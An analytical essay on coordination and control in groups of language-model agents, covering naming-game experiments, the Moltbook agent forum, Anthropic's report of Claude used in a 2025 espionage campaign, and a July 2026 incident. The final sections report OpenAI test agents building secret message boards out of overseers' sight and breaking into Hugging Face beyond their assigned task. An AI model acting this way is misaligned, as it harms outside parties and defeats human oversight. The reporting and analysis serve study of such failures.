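Experimenters can rerun a group of language models as often as they like, with different members or instructions each time, whereas market investigators cannot rerun a day's trading. Experimenters also know whether they gave the group a central controller. The members are usually *agents*, each a copy of a language model with its own prompt and its own record of what has happened so far. Copies of the same model share *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to a prompt.

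### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents would settle on a shared name if nobody chose it for them. In the standard version, 24 agents could use any of ten letters as the name. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt described its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. The program listed the letters in a new random order each time, so the agents could not agree simply by taking the first one.

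With all four models, the groups came to use a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. No agent had a special role, and the program that paired them did not favour any letter, so these groups had no controller.

Some letters were more likely to win than others. Agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A in their first game, and the groups settled on A. When agents could choose only Q or M, their first choices were almost evenly split, but most groups still settled on M. The researchers then took groups that had settled on one letter and added committed agents, which always gave the other letter.

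| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call the preference for M a collective bias, because it appears in groups whose members show no bias when tested alone. The evidence is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. If Claude groups were equally likely to settle on either letter, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

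The bias comes from how the agents respond to their past games. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M against an agent playing Q, then switches to Q and meets an agent playing M. It chooses M next 85 per cent of the time. When Q and M are exchanged in that history, it chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent without a preference would make these two choices equally often. All the agents in a group share this response because they have the same weights, and repeated games turn it into agreement on M. The collective bias therefore comes partly from interaction and partly from the shared weights. Testing a single agent could reveal the bias if the agent were given invented histories, but not if its memory were empty.

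Later work suggests that group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen or override a model's preference, or create a new one, and that the effect of group size differs between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence on each agent was about the same or slightly stronger in larger groups, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less.

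### How a minority changes the name

The share of committed agents needed to change the letter ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, though Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 per cent. The Llama 3 figures are less reliable because they come from only three runs each, with a shorter memory. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold also varies with group size but settles at a fixed share in large groups.

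In the flock model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, one member that never changes its heading can redirect all the others. In the naming game, one committed agent is usually not enough to change the others, because an agent that has just succeeded with a letter almost always repeats it. An agent that has used Q successfully in five games will probably use Q again after meeting one agent that says M, but it is more likely to change if it keeps meeting agents that say M.

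The group had already reached agreement without the committed agents, but changing what it had agreed on usually required them. Whoever instructs enough of these agents can therefore control the change without giving orders to the rest of the group.

### Knowledge of the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing a known result from descriptions of such experiments in their training data. They described the rules to 14 models and asked each about them ten times. Most recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge on one choice.

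In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that all the models they asked interpreted the description as a two-player game. They also point out that if every pair kept the first letter it succeeded with, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. Moreover, a group that was only reproducing a known ending should not give up its letter when a committed minority appears.

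The objection is a good reason not to treat these groups as substitutes for human ones, but it does less to weaken the claim that they have no controller. Training may be a common cause of all the agents using the same sensible rule, but an agent cannot work out from its knowledge of coordination games whether to choose Q or M.

A separate experiment shows how easily a common cause can be mistaken for negotiation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) also had 24 agents choose from ten names, but at first listed the names in the same order for everyone. The agents agreed so readily that a shared preference for certain names seemed to explain the result. When each agent received its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of the eight models tested, and the eighth no longer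 reached agreement reliably. Bin Tareaf also changed the treatment of unreadable answers, which had previously counted as the first name on the list, so the order may not account for the whole difference. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided a shared order by shuffling the letters from the start.

### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which agents usually have to do different things to succeed, unlike the naming game, which rewards doing the same thing. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden number. The agents cannot exchange messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

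Suppose the hidden number is 137 and every agent searches by guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, which totals 250 and is too high, and then 12, which totals 120 and is too low. After trying 18 and 15, they are left with 13, which totals 130, and 14, which totals 140. They cannot reach 137 while they all guess the same number. They could succeed if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but copies of one model that receive the same feedback have little reason to split up this way.

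Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt gave the rules and recommended searching by midpoints. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third included a persona and told each agent to consider what others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

### Information decomposition

To find out whether a group was more than a collection of separate guessers, Riedl asked whether its present state predicted its future better than its members did individually. The calculation uses *mutual information*, written *I*, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *V* is the group's error (its total minus the hidden number) and *X*<sub>k</sub> is the difference between agent *k*'s guess and an equal share of the hidden number, the score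 is

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

The first term measures how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next. The second adds up how well each agent's guess, on its own, predicts that next error. If the group's error provides 0.5 bits about the next error and each of the ten guesses provides 0.03, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 bits, so the group's error contains information that the separate guesses do not account for.

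A negative score does not show the opposite. If all ten agents always made the same guess, each guess would predict the next error as well as the total did. The second term would count the same 0.5 bits ten times and the score would be −4.5. Riedl therefore also divided up the information that each pair of agents provided about its own next guesses:

information from both = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

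Information is *redundant* if you can get it from either agent alone, as when two agents always make the same guess and that guess predicts what comes next. It is *synergistic* if you need both agents to get it, as with the animal that changed sides whenever another went right.

A third measure was how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. Riedl also tested whether agents differed consistently in what they guessed or how quickly they changed their guesses.

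| Result | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score *S* above the shuffled baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less clearly |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

The third prompt made agents more different from one another and the group's behaviour more predictable. Three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the predictability came from simple alignment rather than a more complicated arrangement. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl found that success was more likely when synergy and redundancy were both high, but the evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was marginal.

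### What the controls rule out

Riedl's controls address several simpler explanations. Swapping guesses between agents within each round destroys any lasting roles, so comparing the real data with the swapped data shows whether it matters who made which guess. Rearranging the rounds in short blocks destroys most of the connection between one round and later ones. Another analysis removes each agent's trend over time, because agents that narrow their search at different speeds could otherwise seem to complement one another. Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that search strictly by midpoints and do not try to coordinate.

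The results for synergy depend on which control he used. When he sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with the simulated searchers, only the third prompt produced significant synergy. When he kept the three categories but removed the time trends instead, only the other two did. The group score *S* is also weak evidence about any particular group. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, so the positive finding depends on combining results from 600 groups. The third prompt's effect on predictability is much clearer.

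Like transfer entropy, these measures describe prediction and do not by themselves show who influenced whom. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the differences between conditions. But the agents within each group have the same weights and receive the same feedback. The simulated searchers control for this only partly, because they always respond to given feedback in the same way, whereas GPT-4.1 does not. A closer control would give real agents feedback recorded from another group, so their guesses could not affect one another. If the scores stayed the same, the shared feedback would be enough to explain them.

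The third prompt also told agents to complement one another. Whoever wrote it had asked for a division of work but had not fully designed it, because nobody assigned the agents particular roles.

### A fixed order with free choice of roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested how much central direction helps groups of 4 to 256 agents with longer written tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The study reports more than 25,000 task runs, although the totals for its three series add up to 20,810. It compares four main arrangements:

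- Under a *coordinator*, one agent assigns roles to the others, which then work at the same time.
- In the *sequential* arrangement, agents work in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or decides not to contribute.
- In the *broadcast* arrangement, agents announce what they intend to do before making a final choice.
- In the *shared* arrangement, agents choose at the same time and see only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

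In a pilot with eight agents, a separate language model scored the quality of the work from 0.25 to 1. Sequential groups averaged 0.724, groups with a coordinator 0.640, broadcast groups 0.510 and shared groups 0.503. The sequential groups scored 44 per cent higher than the fully autonomous shared groups, but groups with a coordinator also outscored the broadcast and shared groups, which had more autonomy. In a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, sequential groups scored 0.875 and groups with a coordinator 0.767, a difference of 14 per cent. With two other models the difference was about 12 per cent.

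The groups of 256 agents, which were not part of this comparison, worked on simple tasks and did about as well as groups of 64. About 45 per cent of the agents in the largest groups contributed nothing.

The sequential groups had no coordinator among their members, but calling them self-organised overstates the agents' role, because Dochkina fixed the order in advance and a program enforced it. Among 16 agents there are 240 possible direct influences of one agent on another, and a fixed order rules out half of them. The first agent can influence all the others, while the last can influence none. The first agent's advantage comes from its position, like that of a bird others follow because it is in front. Shuffling the order between runs of the same task would show how much the early agents determine the result.

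The comparison also changed two things at once. Agents in the sequential groups chose their own roles and saw one another's finished work, whereas those under a coordinator did neither. Dochkina attributes much of the advantage to seeing finished work, which seems plausible. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having a coordinator assign the roles and then letting the agents work in order, each seeing what the earlier ones had done. If these groups did as well as the groups that chose their own roles, free choice of roles would not be the reason for the improvement.

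Dochkina also reports that hierarchies formed without anyone assigning them. Their average depth, measured as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another's work, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. It was 1.56 for the hardest tasks and 1.22 for the easiest. But an agent can build on another's report without taking orders from it, so a deeper chain is not evidence of command. In another set of experiments in the same study, depth stayed at 1.0 regardless of group size.

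The study also includes a removal test, in which groups of 32 agents recovered their quality within one round after losing either a random agent or a "hub" agent. This result is consistent with a group that has no controller, but also with one in which another agent quickly took over as controller. All the agents were connected to one another, so it is unclear what made one of them a hub.

### Shared weights as a common cause

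Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, and copies can make the same mistake at the same time without influencing one another. If each of 100 agents fails in 1 per cent of trials and the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail together about once in 13 million trials. If the failures all come from one shared flaw that is triggered in 1 per cent of trials, all 100 agents fail together once in 100 trials.

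Testing a single agent would show a 1 per cent failure rate both in the group whose agents fail independently and in the group whose agents share a flaw. On average, one agent in 100 fails per trial in either group. The difference appears only when the tester looks at several agents at once. If one agent fails, any other agent in that trial has a 1 per cent chance of failing when failures are independent, but is certain to fail when the flaw is shared. A tester who runs the whole group with the shared flaw 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

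Agents with shared weights fail together only when something triggers the same flaw in all of them. Suppose a certain phrase on a web page makes the model fail, and 1 per cent of pages contain it. If every agent reads the same page, they all fail or none does. If each reads a different page chosen at random, they fail independently, even though they have the same flaw. But agents working on one task often read the same instructions and documents.

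The weights are not a controller, and removing one agent would not stop the others from failing. An investigator can look for the weights' influence by running the agents separately. In the naming game, separate agents prefer A when they can choose from the whole alphabet, so shared weights explain most of that agreement. When the choice is between Q and M, separate agents split almost evenly, so they need to interact to agree on M. Another useful test is to replace some of the copies with a different model, though models from different companies may have learnt similar habits from similar text. This test would also be useful in the pricing experiments with language models.

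### Which agent caused the failure?

When a group of agents fails at a task, its developers usually want to know which agent to correct. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this question into a test for language models in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They consider runs in which agents act one at a time. An action in a failed run is a *decisive error* if the group would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the run continued from there. They define the agent that made the earliest decisive error as responsible for the failure.

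For example, a planning agent asks for a company's sales in 2023 when the task concerns 2024. A research agent finds the 2023 figure, and a third agent uses it in a correct calculation. The planning agent made the first error, and correcting its request would have saved the task, though the research agent could also have saved it by noticing the wrong year.

Zhang and colleagues collected failure records from 127 groups of agents and had people mark the agent and step responsible for each failure. They then tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The models read the records but did not rerun the tasks, so they faced much the same difficulty as a biologist looking for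 a group's leader in recordings.

Later methods have improved on this. Alva West and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to work through what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It found the right step in about 47 per cent of failures in automatically generated groups and 29 per cent in groups that people had designed, so it would still send a developer to the wrong step more often than the right one. Guibin Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more experimental approach, training a model called AgenTracer on runs in which they had corrected a wrong action or inserted an error.

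Some failures have no single responsible agent, so better accuracy would not solve every problem. If the planner asks for the wrong year and the third agent would miscalculate whatever figure it received, the task fails even when one of them is corrected. Under the definition, neither mistake is then a decisive error. The same can happen when agents share a flaw, because correcting it in one leaves the others to fail.

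In Riedl's guessing game, too many guesses would count as decisive errors under the definition. When all ten agents guess 12 and the hidden number is 137, any one of them could have saved the round by guessing 29 instead. Blaming one agent would be arbitrary, because they all did the same thing. A developer would do better to change the prompt so that the agents stop making identical guesses.

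## AI agent activity that people were directing

Laboratory researchers write the prompts for their agents, so they know what they told the agents to do. On the open internet, owners instruct their agents in private, so someone who reads an agent's posts cannot tell whether its owner dictated them, suggested the topic or had nothing to do with them.

This problem became prominent in January 2026, when Moltbook opened. Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are meant to post and people may only read. An agent registers with a digital key and need not name a human operator, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with imagery of claws and moulting, and to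 have published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. News outlets around the world reported that the agents had done this spontaneously.

### Who could post on Moltbook

Reasons to doubt this soon emerged, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises them. The security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

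Owners influence ordinary posts too. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which they set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some of these files are detailed, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. Moltbook also supplied a file that suggested topics, including life as an AI agent. An owner who only writes such a file is the agent's designer, while one who keeps telling the agent what to post controls it.

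Even if all 17,000 owners had dictated every word their agents posted, Moltbook would have had no central controller unless someone was also directing the owners.

### The regularity of posting

Li used the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents that owners had left alone from agents they were prompting. An OpenClaw agent wakes at set intervals, four hours or more on Moltbook, then looks at the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person might prompt it at any time.

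The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 and the distances from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average squared distance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours.

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
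|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 15 | 4 | 6.35 | 1.6 |

Both agents in the table post every four hours on average, but the second posts in a burst and then goes quiet. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the forum's first fortnight. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times that the test requires, so it gives no result for the other 82 per cent. Of the agents tested, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

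Regular timing shows that an agent keeps to a schedule, but not that it acts independently. Suppose a marketer writes every post for 50 accounts and sets a timer to release one from each account every four hours. All 50 accounts would have a coefficient near 0 and would wrongly count as autonomous.

The test can also miss autonomous agents that post selectively. Suppose an agent that nobody prompts wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. In the long run, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). If it posts at half its wakings, the coefficient is 0.71. The coefficient falls below 0.5, as the test requires for autonomy, only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the time.

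Li looked for support by comparing timing with two other signs of human involvement: promotional or forced-sounding language, and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li concludes that the three signs capture different aspects of human influence. That may be right, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human influence.

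### The shutdown as a check

The main check on the method therefore came from an unplanned shutdown. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, for 44 hours by Li's account. When it reopened, every agent's login had expired, so its owner had to reconnect it. Li found that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and took this as confirmation that human-run agents had come back first.

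This check is weaker than it looks because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. A quick return therefore suggests an attentive owner, but not necessarily one who writes the agent's posts. Li also reports that 47.9 per cent of agents looked autonomous in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did. If either order of return supports the method, the shutdown could not have produced evidence against it. The overall figure of 36.9 per cent also differs from the 54.8 per cent in the main results.

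The dates are also inconsistent. Li gives closing and reopening times that are almost 68 hours apart. Reopening a day earlier would fit the 44 hours, and Li records comments from 2 February, when the forum was supposedly still closed. If the forum did reopen a day earlier and the calculation used the later date, the "first six hours" began about a day after the reopening.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself made agents look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it would have 24 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its coefficient would be 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing gaps of under a second, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If that gap stayed in, most agents that posted on both sides of the shutdown would look irregular whoever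 ran them. Agents that joined later would not have this gap, so the early returners could look more irregular than the rest even if owners made no difference.

Li has published the analysis code and derived data, so another researcher could remove the gap and recalculate. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges having no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted. Researchers could create one by running their own agents, prompting some by hand and leaving the rest unprompted.

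### Where the religion came from

Li traced six themes that had made headlines by searching for keywords and identifying who wrote the earliest match for each. In the post that founded Crustafarianism, on 29 January, the author announced that 63 seats for prophets were still vacant. That author posted irregularly, as did the first authors to post about consciousness and cryptocurrency. The first author to match the anti-human keywords had a coefficient of 0.88, in the ambiguous range.

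No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence that people started them. Li could classify the first author for only four of the six themes. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous and all agents are equally likely to start a theme, there is about a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four began with an autonomous agent. The keywords were also broad. Those for anti-human posts included "humans are", which would match a remark that humans are asleep.

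Li also cites as evidence that the themes became less common after the shutdown. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts, and Li infers that people had been keeping it going. However, the phrase "my human" also became about four times less common, and Li attributes that to the forum's own suggestions, not to owners. The themes may also have faded on their own, as internet fads often do.

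Even if a person wrote the founding post, agents could have spread the religion without prompting, in which case the person started Crustafarianism but did not control it. Li notes that about 91 per cent of the material on the six themes was new posts and only 9 per cent was replies, and takes this as a sign of broadcasting. But if an agent read about the religion and wrote its own post, that post would also be counted in the 91 per cent.

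The claim that agents spontaneously founded a religion has little support, because people could write or prompt any post on the forum. It is plausible but unproven that a particular person founded it.

### Four busy accounts

Li found better evidence of human direction in the comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of them, or 32 per cent of those Li had collected up to 5 February, and nearly all of the four accounts' comments with a usable date were posted that day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one operator ran all four with a script. If Li is right, a hidden-hand explanation fits this case, because accounts that looked separate were carrying out one person's plan.

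The number of operators is less certain. The accounts' comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, and Li concedes that this could be a sign of several operators. Separate scripts might also comment close together because they were watching the same list of new posts.

The 32 per cent figure depends on which comments a researcher has. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered 2.2 million comments from the forum's first 12 days. The 131,399 comments would be only 6 per cent of those.

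### Other studies of Moltbook

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people can direct agents that run on a regular schedule. The researchers studied 30,076 agents selected for their regular schedules, then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Every owner they interviewed had configured the agent personally and given it guidance or source material. Owners of the agents with the most varied output also tended to revise this material when the posts became repetitive. These owners had volunteered, so they may be more involved than most, but their agents show that Li's low-variation group can include agents under human influence.

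Brach and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts. The peak could also have occurred because some agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night. A very high rate of posting is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who chose the content. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, but did not check that all the accounts were non-human.

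In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed about 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents' posts had little to do with their public self-descriptions. They set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings of posts and descriptions would exceed, and only 5.8 per cent of the real pairings exceeded it. This counts against the idea that owners determined everything by writing a persona, although an owner's private instructions may differ from the public description.

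Short pieces of code for creating a digital token made up 57 per cent of all the posts in their data, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. The prospect of acquiring tokens could have attracted many owners at once, so this uniformity does not require someone to direct the accounts. Agents elsewhere on the forum complained about these posts. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms, but an annoyed owner could just as easily have prompted a complaint.

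### The espionage campaign of 2025

In an earlier case, people were clearly involved, but there was disagreement about how much they had done. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described a spying operation against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators did the rest. They chose the targets and decided when to move from gathering information to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In a blog post about the report, Anthropic said the operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target.

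The report gives times for two stages of the work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. On those figures, people supplied between 1 and 14 per cent of the working time.

People can control an operation while doing only a small share of the work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how people supervised Claude. Claude compiled a list of what it had found, then waited for a person to review it before going on to the next step. The operation would presumably have stopped there if the operators had walked away. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

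The operators therefore meet the definition of a controller. One part of the system used Claude to divide the work into tasks and pass them to other copies of Claude, which makes that part a coordinator. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is better evidence of what such agents would do with nobody approving their steps.

The estimate of human effort is probably too low. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, and could see only how the group used Claude. Klein said that people built the surrounding software and that this was the hardest part. The estimate would leave out any planning and programming they did elsewhere. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so people had to check its results.

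Anthropic also cited the speed of the requests as proof that Claude was working autonomously. The blog post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and a correction the next day changed it to thousands in total, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing, so software must have been sending the requests. As with the regular posts on Moltbook, the speed shows that the requests were automated, but not who decided what the software should do.

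The Fox Business headline *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* called the campaign "autonomous", whereas the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous". The committee's wording better fits how the work was divided between the hackers and the AI.

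### Doubts about the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with other firms and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's work had been. Her objection bears most directly on the 80 to 90 per cent figure. An Anthropic manager repeated it to Congress in December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, but this added no support for it.

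Others doubted the campaign's autonomy altogether. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can get them to do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. A company with a motive to exaggerate should provide independent evidence, but its figures may still be right.

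Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the operators. Klein said this was because their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

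In this case a regular working week was a sign of people with office jobs, although Li took regular timing as a sign of a machine. The schedule is weak evidence of who employed them, since other organisations keep the same hours and an impostor could imitate them. The overlap with earlier groups is stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine it. When Fox Business reported the story, no independent agency had confirmed the attribution, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called it "unfounded speculation".

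Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model instead of a Chinese one. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Her explanation makes the attribution harder to test, because both secrecy and carelessness would then fit a Chinese operation.

Anthropic has since reported more cases with a similar division of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people often oversaw the operations rather than carrying them out themselves. These cases make Tentler's doubt harder to sustain, although they come from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that it selected the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common this arrangement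 is.

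## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person chose the target or approved the main steps, whereas people had done both in the espionage campaign. OpenAI had told each agent to break into a test program through one particular flaw, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Investigators took nearly six weeks to publish a full account of how hundreds of agents had worked together, and descriptions of the attacker changed several times in the meantime.

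### From one attacker to 1,200 agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the break-in to an "autonomous agent framework" that had carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. It referred to "the actor" and "the attacker", and mentioned "command-and-control" that moved between public services. The company did not know which language model was involved.

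In security, command-and-control is the channel through which an intruder sends orders to computers it has taken over. The term was accurate, because OpenAI later found that one of its agents had set up such a channel. But the channel was for controlling Hugging Face's machines, not the agents, and a reader could easily have taken the term as evidence that someone was commanding the agents. Hugging Face also wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity" in a log of more than 17,000 events. A decoy implies a strategist trying to mislead the defenders, but hundreds of agents trying things that failed could leave similar traces.

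OpenAI did not at first connect the break-in with its own tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate agents under test, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigation also found an OpenAI address and the same outside storage account, and matches like these are a much more reliable way to identify an intruder than office hours.

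On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" was responsible, but later in the statement it described what "the model" had searched for. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) both use the singular in their headlines, although Fatimah's article itself refers to models. The headlines were nearly right about the model, because copies of one internal research model made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. But identifying one model does not establish how many agents took part or whether they cooperated.

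Hugging Face revised its account too. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists a correction to the length of the campaign and a clarification on 30 July that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had no part in OpenAI's use of it.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed on 5 August that the agents had used a secret message board. OpenAI had also let three researchers from the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

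Some OpenAI staff had seen part of this explanation before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals that the company missed.

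### The founder and its successor

OpenAI began the tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the test program using the specified flaw. The agents shared a service for installing software, and some noticed traces of the others there.

Late on 8 July, an agent that would later call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. This became the board that the attackers used. Other agents had begun exchanging messages on a different board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about them.

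Even earlier boards had appeared during training in May and again in late June. OpenAI erased the June messages on 6 July when it replaced the shared service, and two days later the agents had two new boards. Boards kept reappearing, which suggests that they did not depend on any particular founder. However, the agents may not have invented each one afresh, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards existed.

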